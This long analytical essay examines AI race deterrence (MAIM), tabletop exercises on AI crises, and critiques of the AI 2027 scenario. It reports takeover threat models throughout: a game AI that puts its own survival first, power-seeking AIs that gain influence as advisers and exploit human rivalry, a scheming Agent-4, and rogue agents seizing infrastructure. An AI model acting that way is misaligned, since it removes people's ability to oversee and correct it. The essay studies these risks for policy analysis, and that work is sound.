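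Speed is another problem. David Abecassis, writing in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks AI that improves itself might advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Even in *AI 2027*, a fast scenario, nine months pass between AI overtaking the best human programmers and superintelligence. That is probably long enough for a rival to notice, but not long enough to escalate gradually through a series of warnings.

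OpenAI was slow to recognise what its own agents were doing in the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that even insiders can miss a lot. Finding out whether AI was running the research would be easier, but a spy agency would have far less access.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks has said that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, for example, should trigger sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could respond. A country can also approach that threshold through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. And it can't easily limit its progress to ordinary software work, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too.

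Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But a country gives up little by staying well short of such an attack, while an AI company that avoids anything close to automated research will probably fall behind.

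Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Inspectors could monitor both more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Damage that lasts

Sabotage may delay a rival project less than the attacker hopes. Abecassis notes that a developer can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

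*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, mentions two ways to do more damage. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set AI back by years. China could also, much more cheaply, claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. The American military might then not trust the model with sensitive work, even if the claim was false.

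A delay can also just change which project is ahead. If OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and sabotage delays it by six months, DeepCent ends up four months ahead and becomes the natural target. Sabotage slows the race as a whole only if it delays both projects or if the attacker slows down too.

### Keeping an attack limited

The attacks most likely to cause a lasting delay are also the most likely to start a war, so in the example above, China can't raise its chance of success to 60% and assume the risk of war will stay at 10%. Even a cyberattack might be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

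Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer war to being dominated whether or not anyone had a theory of deterrence. They want governments to agree in advance on the steps of the escalation ladder and to talk regularly about what would trigger them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want datacentres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

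Governments would be tempted to attack rival AI projects even without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the policy of deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. But a government that expects its rival to follow MAIM has an extra reason to strike first. Each side may fear that the other is about to attack because it has overestimated its opponent's progress. Regular talks would help reduce this fear, but the two governments might no longer be talking by then.

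### What a country gains by stopping

In its 2025 response to MAIM, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND objected that the threat of sabotage gives a country no reason to stop its AI project. The country loses the project whether it stops or its rivals destroy it.

Suppose domination would be worth 100 points more to the leader than the present balance, and rivals' sabotage would defeat 90% of attempts but leave the leader no worse off than it is now. Trying is then worth an average of 10 points and stopping is worth nothing, so the leader tries. To deter it, rivals would have to make each failure set the leader back by more than about 11 points, or make restraint worth more than 10.

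Making failure worse for a state means threatening things other than its AI project, which makes war more likely. Rewarding restraint seems safer, and the obvious reward is for its rival to stop too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a country determined to race. That country might choose less provocative methods, or divert money from research to protecting its datacentres. If it refused all inspections, its rivals would at least learn something about its intentions.

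They also see deterrence as a way to get inspections, which governments may not accept without pressure. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get inspections. Spying might provide enough information to start the process, though probably with more mistakes.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%, which is too low to rely on but high enough that an AI company's leaders would be foolish to ignore it.

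### Protecting AI instead

RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to promise not to attack Chinese AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress.

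This could reduce the fear of losing, which is the first of the five premises. But it would not give anyone more time to align a system, and datacentres that can survive a Chinese attack may also be harder for Americans to shut down if the AI inside them goes rogue.

### Sabotage in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 and the United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage. Neither action slows the race. Abecassis similarly says that covert sabotage is common in the tabletop exercises he has encountered, but that even unrestricted attacks have not halted AI development.

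In October, OpenBrain's executives dismiss sabotage as extreme, but they are thinking only of an American attack on DeepCent. They don't seem to consider that China might bomb OpenBrain, the threat that would restrain them under MAIM. A believable Chinese threat could have changed the two votes needed to stop Agent-4. It could also have persuaded the committee to go faster, in the hope of finishing before China attacked.

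### Datacentres that are easy to destroy

In *AI 2040*, governments deliberately make their computing power easy to destroy, an arrangement AI Futures Project calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. Under a 2029 deal between America and China, America builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that, if the deal collapses, these arrangements let the countries destroy the computing power they have added since it began without killing many people or starting a world war.

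They need this option because the deal pauses software progress while the number of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

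MAIM relies on whatever weaknesses datacentres already have, and on each state's own judgement of when to attack. *AI 2040* replaces these with agreed weaknesses and a treaty that inspectors can check. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare. This should make violations much easier to see and shorten disputes over what counts as one. But the plan does not settle who makes the decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, objects that it describes the stalemate in detail but has no real decision procedures.

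Forethought worries that inspectors might take days to find a violation, which could be too long. The cheating country might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or sent troops to defend its datacentres. But its main concern is that the other country would choose not to act. If America cheated and China responded, both would lose their new datacentres. To stop either from rebuilding quickly, they would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

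China would lose more than America by enforcing the deal. In the 2040 scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power and America has 35%. Each country also keeps its older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and America has ten times as many of those. Enforcement would therefore reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheating country's datacentres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI control of weapons because rivals don't trust each other, which is almost exactly the fifth premise. If those systems were misaligned, they could invent a violation or ignore a real one.

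It also suggests limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, so that there is less to destroy if the deal fails. The drawback is that large models reasoning in readable text are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones reasoning in neuralese.

### Domination or misalignment

One advantage of MAIM against misalignment is that China would not need to decide whether Agent-4 was scheming, the question that divided OpenBrain's committee. If automated research were the trigger, China would have grounds to act even if the warning signs were inconclusive.

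Sabotaging a rival's AI does nothing about the attacker's own, which may be just as misaligned. A developer that expects sabotage will also keep more secrets, so fewer outsiders can check its work. If its model behaves strangely, the developer could blame tampering by a rival rather than misalignment.

Theft is a particularly bad form of sabotage in this respect because it makes a misaligned system harder to shut down. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, called theft arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A narrower gap may reassure a government that fears domination.

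The deal in *AI 2040* depends much more on fear of misalignment. Forethought argues that China would fall further behind by enforcing the deal, so both governments would have to remain convinced for years that a rushed superintelligence might escape everyone's control. A later president who thought the AI was safe would have little reason to destroy most of the economy.

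## Tabletop exercises and strategy games

No government has had to choose between attacking a rival's datacentres and letting that rival build superintelligence. Several organisations run *tabletop exercises* about decisions like this, in which players take the roles of leaders, companies or countries and work through an imaginary crisis in a few hours. Some of the scenarios described earlier draw on these games, and the players often behave much like the scenarios' characters. Whether this similarity is evidence for the scenarios depends mostly on how much the rules leave open.

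### One turn of a game

Most exercises proceed in turns. Players learn what has happened, negotiate, and decide what to do, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, often with dice, and describes the new situation.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules of one such game, Intelligence Rising. The game usually has four teams of two or three people, who play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. A team may take two policy actions per turn, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack, and it divides its research capacity between projects. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's.

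Here is an invented turn that uses these rules and some typical moves. Alphabet is one step away from "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. During the negotiations, Alphabet promises the American government that it will finish its safety research first, and the government offers more visas for AI researchers in return. The Chinese government and Tencent teams sit together and suspect that Alphabet is hiding something.

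The teams then write down their moves. Alphabet secretly puts most of its research capacity into the final step. The American government spends one action on the visas and the other on winning the next election. China and Tencent combine their "cyber power", one of the scores that each team builds up, to steal Alphabet's research. The facilitator compares the two sides' scores, rolls a die and rules that the theft succeeds. Alphabet and Tencent can now both deploy the technology.

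In Intelligence Rising, no player controls the AI. Each team that deploys it rolls a die to find out whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. A careful team can therefore lose because of a careless one. If the Alphabet and Tencent teams each had a 70% chance of passing the roll, the chance that both would pass would be 49%.

### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how often things happened in words, not numbers:

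| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies race when all research is public | Almost always |
| Governments race through companies they support | Most games |
| Governments race each other directly | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacks the leader to stop it | Quite a few games |
| Players agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly | Few games |
| Someone breaks such an agreement | Usually |
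| A team delays deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the deploying team it could wait. If 40 teams had made this choice independently and none had waited, we could be fairly confident that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait under these rules.

In some games, players paused before anyone had built the most advanced AI. This often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it may be less realistic. These early pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that slowing down is easier before the leader is far above the safety threshold.

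The figures in the table come largely from memory, because facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators listed the lessons separately before a fourth researcher helped them group the answers, but they had been swapping experiences for years. They also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, which they acknowledge could bias the results. They describe the game as mainly educational and would like other teams to run their own games for comparison.

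The rules encourage racing too. The designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments regulated them or planned early, and each team has its own victory conditions. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would consider the possibility, though the game's pace turned out to be more accurate than their own forecasts. Because the rules encourage racing, the racing in this game is weak evidence that companies would race in reality.

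The refusal to wait is more informative because the facilitator offered a real choice. But several teams often reached the technology only on the final turn, when waiting would have meant ending the game without it. Players may also have wanted to see what would happen.

It's unclear which way the choice of players biases this result. Many already worried about AI risk, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism conferences, where such worries are common. I would expect these players to be unusually careful, which makes it more striking that they didn't wait. But they had probably heard many stories about reckless AI companies and may have been imitating them.

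The same problem affects the finding that China is at least as careful as the United States. Players were mostly Europeans and Americans, and many were less comfortable playing China than a Western government, so the finding reflects how they imagine Chinese leaders.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project drew on tabletop exercises for both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In its exercise, a person plays the AI.

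Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes taking part in a tabletop exercise in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played roles, including the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The dice produced an AI that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil.

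The dice roll can also make the AI aligned or give it a mixture of goals, so the game doesn't always assume misalignment. But the facilitators still choose the odds. A run of bad endings could result from pessimistic odds, which would make it weak evidence of what companies or governments would do.

Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's. That could make the games too optimistic. The facilitator can compensate by ruling that an AI's plan works, but then the outcome depends on the facilitator's view of what superintelligence can do.

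Most public information about how the games end comes from players' accounts of individual games, which don't show how often the AI wins. In one game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the worried and competent government was China's, and the AIs won easily.

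In the second game, China had less computing power and fewer allies to offer, and it couldn't persuade even Brazil to back its proposal. If the American government and the leading company didn't fear a takeover, China could do little to change their minds. This suggests that American leaders' beliefs matter more than Chinese leaders', which is consistent with *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of a treaty in November. But these were only two games, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese players could have pushed harder for an early deal. They had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

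The AI in the second game sought power but obeyed some ethical limits. American companies tested mainly for extreme misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided, so they didn't detect the problem, and there was no equivalent of the memo about Agent-4. Once AIs were capable enough, everyone important needed one as an adviser, which gave the AIs influence. They also took advantage of conflicts between humans. This supports the premise that rivalry gives a misaligned system power, provided that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

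### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After" games, in which players act as American officials advising the President and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND has now run hundreds, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

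Players who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. How aggressive players were also depended on how long they thought they had to act and whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage.

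The exercise is some of the better evidence about how officials might decide, because it puts players in a race without telling them how to respond. It suggests that a government's choice would depend heavily on which people made it, as the OpenBrain committee's choice does. However, players responded to claims about capabilities, not to evidence that a particular system was misaligned.

Another RAND exercise does involve a rogue AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a second report called *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs with 50 players in all, including 17 current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits robots, vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players don't know who is responsible until a week later, when they learn that the attackers are AI agents spreading around the world and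 taking over factories.

Before they knew this, players kept asking whether China was responsible. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. A misaligned system might therefore benefit from rivalry without making deals or persuading anyone, because each government would suspect the other and waste the days when cooperation would help most.

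RAND scripted the AI's actions, so the exercise can't show whether a real system would escape or attack. Good decisions in the first turn also couldn't prevent the second. The games are much better suited to identifying what officials would need in a crisis than to prediction. Smith and colleagues use them to identify needs such as a faster way to trace an attack and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

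*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a related exercise about misuse, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model built with government support, to carry out cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, and the officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Both problems could also make a government slow to stop a misaligned system, even without a foreign rival.

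### Language models as players

Language models can now take the roles of leaders and companies. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that tested whether AI could credibly imitate a state. In it, NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run opponent in an Arctic crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform that lets language models play wargames.

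Using AI models as players makes it easy to repeat a game many times, but different models play differently. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human might, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. So the choice of model could affect the result as much as the choice of human players does.

*AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has language models play their own developers in an AI race. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, and models from Google and DeepSeek play those companies. A jury scores their behaviour and updates the simulated world each turn. This could help researchers study how the models behave in competition, but training doesn't give a model its developer's private plans or the executives' fear of losing. The models may also have learned from *AI 2027* and similar stories how such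 a race is supposed to go.

### What the rules have already decided

The exercises test different parts of the argument because they fix different things in advance:

| Exercise | Fixed in advance | Players decide | Dice or facilitator decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A contest between four rivals, fast AI progress | Whether to race, cooperate, attack or wait | Whether the AI is safe, whether attacks work |
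| AI Futures Project's exercise | Speed of AI progress, starting situation | What governments, companies and the AI do | The AI's values, whether plans work |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, an American claim of AGI | What to advise the President | Nothing that changes the second turn |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | A rogue AI's cyberattack | What to advise the President | Nothing that changes the second turn |

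None of these games can show that, in the real world, rivals are close or the leading system is misaligned, because the organisers set those conditions or roll dice for them. They are more useful for studying whether people carry on despite a danger and how rivalry affects what they do next.

The facilitator's influence is an old problem in wargaming. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargamers' methods to AI grading, cites a 2013 article by the wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin that calls adjudication the devil in the machine of war gaming. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by someone who has played the AI Futures Project's game, expresses a wish for games that respond accurately to creative strategies. Instead, the facilitator has to make quick decisions. A player's proposal for an unusual treaty may fail because the facilitator expects treaties to fail.

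The games and the scenarios also influence each other. Exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the exercise Adler played then used the scenario's timeline. If such a game ends like the scenario, the two are not independent predictions.

Imaginary stakes are harder to correct for. A player who stops the AI on the first turn may spoil the game for the others, while a real chief executive who does so may lose a company. Carrying on is also riskier in reality, because the executive may die, and nobody knows how these differences balance out.

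### When a game counts against a scenario

A game is evidence against a step in a scenario if the rules let players choose whether to take that step and players in a similar position repeatedly choose something else. One game that ends differently from *AI 2027* doesn't refute it, since Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures.

A few games in which a company with a two-month lead shut down a suspicious system would be more informative than many in which it didn't. Suppose players would carry on despite ambiguous warnings in 80% of games if real leaders would do the same, and still in 70% if real leaders would stop, because stopping makes the game dull. A game in which players carry on would raise the odds that real leaders would do so by only about 14%, while a game in which they stop would lower those odds by a third.

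The successful American pause supports the claim that a pause could work if leaders wanted one. It isn't evidence that they would want one, because the organisers had made the government unusually cautious.

In one run of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to set off an explosion of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes that risk and builds Agent-5. A misaligned AI might therefore have the same reason to slow down as humans do, but it might also have the same reason to continue, since another company's AI could go ahead anyway.

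Intelligence Rising casts some doubt on another part of *AI 2027*. In the scenario's race ending, China considers war but doesn't start one, whereas the runner-up attacks the leader in quite a few games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw military conflict improve a game's outcome. It destroyed datacentres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly. That is also a problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of such attacks to make everyone more careful.

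The 43 games of Intelligence Rising support the premise that those in charge continue AI development despite the risk of misalignment, though the rules reward finishing first. No published game has clearly counted against this premise.

A stronger test would run the same exercise perhaps 40 times, randomly placing the nearest rival two months behind in half the games and two years behind in the rest. Players would see the same ambiguous evidence of misalignment in every game, and play would continue for several turns after their decision, even if they stopped. The organisers would record their predictions in advance, and facilitators who didn't know the purpose would judge the outcomes. If players stopped just as often with a two-month lead as with a two-year one, the result would count against the claim that people fail to stop because the race is close. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment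 had some of this rigour, but its players chose between two buttons and never had to decide whether to trust an AI.

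## Whether detailed scenarios are too specific to be plausible

*AI 2027* gives the month of the committee's vote, the vote count, and the number of servers from which Chinese spies copy Agent-2. The chance that all these details come true is practically zero, as it is for any detailed account of the future, including optimistic ones. The more serious worry is that the details make an unlikely outcome seem likely.

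### The conjunction rule

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either event. This is the *conjunction rule*. People often break it when the second event helps explain the first, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*.

In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was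 more than three times the first, although an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension.

Adding a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a businessman under police investigation. The students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. The race provides a motive in *AI 2027*. "The committee keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind" may sound more likely than "the committee keeps using Agent-4", though the second statement also includes cases where it carries on out of greed or optimism.

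In his essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the conjunction fallacy to futurists and warned that people may accept a large set of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong. He later co-wrote the Sable story, so he presumably doesn't think the fallacy rules out scenarios altogether.

A forecaster who hadn't considered an invasion of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after hearing that one was possible. The mistake is to rate the invasion and the break together as more likely than a break from any cause. Likewise, a reader can learn from *AI 2027* that a committee might keep a suspicious AI system running, as long as they still think a loss of control by any route is more likely than this particular story.

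Estimating the parts before the whole also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about the men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. That share fell to 31% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

### The five premises at 70% each

If the five premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

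But the five premises are probably not independent. If leaders believe that superintelligence will decide everything, they are more likely to fear losing, cut safety, ignore warnings and hand weapons over to AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be frantic, with each premise 90% likely, or calm, with each 50% likely. Each premise is still 70% likely overall. All five hold 59% of the time in the frantic world and 3% in the calm one, an average of 31%.

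Correlation between premises can also lower the probability that they are all true. For example, a frantic race might cause accidents alarming enough to make leaders more willing to stop. In principle, if five premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

The same outcome can also come about in other ways. The argument doesn't need the second premise, for a start. If the chain breaks elsewhere, a misaligned system might still gain lasting power because nobody noticed it, because it escaped in time, or because people slowly came to depend on it. The last row of this table puts the chance of that at 15%:

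| | Independent premises | Frantic or calm world |
|---|---|---|
| All five premises hold | 17% | 31% |
| The four other than the second hold | 24% | 36% |
| Those four hold, or another route leads to the same outcome | 35% | 46% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, although the chance of each premise is the same throughout. The 15% is only an illustration. Every route requires a misaligned system, so the total can't exceed the chance that such a system exists.

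People can abuse this arithmetic in either direction. A sceptic can lower the estimate by splitting each premise in two and giving each of the ten parts 80%, which sounds generous but yields only 11%. The two halves of a 70% premise should average about 84%. A believer can raise the estimate by adding more routes to catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman worried that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable ones that could happen in many different, individually unlikely ways. Readers of *AI 2027* may therefore overrate its story and underrate outcomes nobody has written a story about, including the many undramatic ways a catastrophe might not happen.

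### Which details matter

Whether a detail matters can be tested by changing it and checking whether the next step still follows. The later events in *AI 2027* would still follow if OpenBrain had another name, the vote were 7–3, or the AIs used a different weapon. They would not follow if DeepCent were two years behind, the evidence against Agent-4 were conclusive, or Agent-4 could not pass its goals on to its successor.

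The year affects the scenario's plausibility indirectly. It isn't part of any of the five premises, and the story could take place in 2032 with few changes. But five more years would give alignment researchers and diplomats more time, which could make several of the premises less likely.

Lifland told Filan that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that it knew were unlikely. He recalled giving Agent-4's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The argument would hold for almost any goals that conflict with human control.

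He also defended including some surprising events. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include anything extraordinary. Yet over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 52%. A story with no strange events can therefore be less realistic than one with a few, even though each one is improbable.

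AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that readers can't easily see which details matter. A scenario has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

### The timeline model

A supplement on timelines defends the scenario's date with a mathematical model. The blogger titotal (2025) went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and thought the model was pretty bad.

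The model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Its simpler version starts from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. At the 80% reliability used here, the time horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025.

The forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even if AI could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond at the start.

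titotal, a computational physicist, accepts that a formula which eventually breaks down can still be useful over a short period. But the data could not show that this was the right formula. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well, one of which reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached a few months. Depending on which points a forecaster ignored and why, six such curves gave dates for the superhuman coder from 2026 to 2035, or never.

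The team also described its preferred version of the model as using a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. titotal objected to people treating "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and attaching them to a story, but not to rough models or science fiction in themselves.

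Lifland and Kokotajlo offered titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. After corrections to the model, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July. To the team's credit, it had published the code, and titotal could not have found most of these problems without it.

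The critique weakens the scenario's date much more than its plot. Whether a committee would shut down Agent-4 does not depend on the shape of this curve. The claim that two months is a huge lead does depend on AI speeding up research, but that speedup comes from a separate supplement, which titotal did not examine. However, Lifland told Filan that the team wrote the timeline forecast fairly late, and that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The model therefore mainly explained a date the team had already chosen.

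### The most likely year and the median

The team usually replies to criticism of the date by saying that 2027 was its most likely year, not its median. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

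By publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered would unfold more slowly. The team considered moving every date back a year but decided that this would take too long and change little. After newspapers misreported the team's forecasts, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguished the median forecasts from the scenario's dates.

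The reply is correct, and the team said much of this in a footnote from the start. But the team also called its scenario a best guess and put a year in the title, so it's not very surprising that people take the year as its forecast.

### A slower world

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month as *AI 2027*, disputes much more than the scenario's date. It argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did, because businesses and institutions take years to reorganise around a new tool. If so, a two-month lead in the lab would matter little, because the world would need years to make use of either company's model. That would weaken both the fear of losing the race and the idea that an AI could quickly gain power through armies and factories.

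Slow adoption would not protect OpenBrain from Agent-4, however, because Agent-4 does its most important work inside OpenBrain, which built it and adopts it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the later part of the story, where AI takes over the economy and the armed forces in about a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. A reader who can't decide between the two views is in much the same position as someone who can't tell whether the world will be frantic or calm, and shouldn't treat the premises as independent when calculating a scenario's probability.

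The two teams narrowed their dispute in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They agree that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't rely on training alone. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself or improve itself unmonitored, and they favour transparency, independent audits, and governments that can keep track of AI development.

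Surprisingly, both teams think it would be dangerous to do roughly what OpenBrain does. They mostly disagree about whether any company will soon be able to do it. The article also predicted that AI would keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the *AI 2027* team's forecasts from a year later.

### Persuasion by story

Lifland told Filan that one reason for writing a scenario was that a danger "feels more pressing or real" in one than in an abstract argument. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Neither makes the events more likely. AI Futures Project itself warns that the *simulation heuristic*, people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, can affect writers as well as readers.

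Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), on how governments use scenarios, warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to stick too closely to their first estimate. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because the team feared that a single ending would make it seem overconfident. But the endings don't diverge until October 2027. Both include a stolen model, a misaligned Agent-4 and a Chinese competitor two months behind, so the second ending doesn't make readers question any of these.

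The best argument for detailed scenarios is that they expose weak plans. AI Futures Project gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for harm. Such a law would do little to change OpenBrain's choice about Agent-4, because nobody would sue OpenBrain after an AI takeover. Similarly, supporters of the plan to "beat China" rarely explain what America would do with a one-year lead.

Writing a detailed scenario exposed a gap in the team's own ideas. The team wanted America and China to agree on a pause in *AI 2040*, but realised while writing it that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology, and changed its real policy priorities.

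However, a plan's failure in one scenario may reflect the scenario's assumptions more than the plan's flaws. A measure that keeps companies out of a desperate race will look useless in a scenario that starts with one. The AI Futures Project accepts that people can reject the scenario instead of the plan, and that a good plan should work in many plausible futures.

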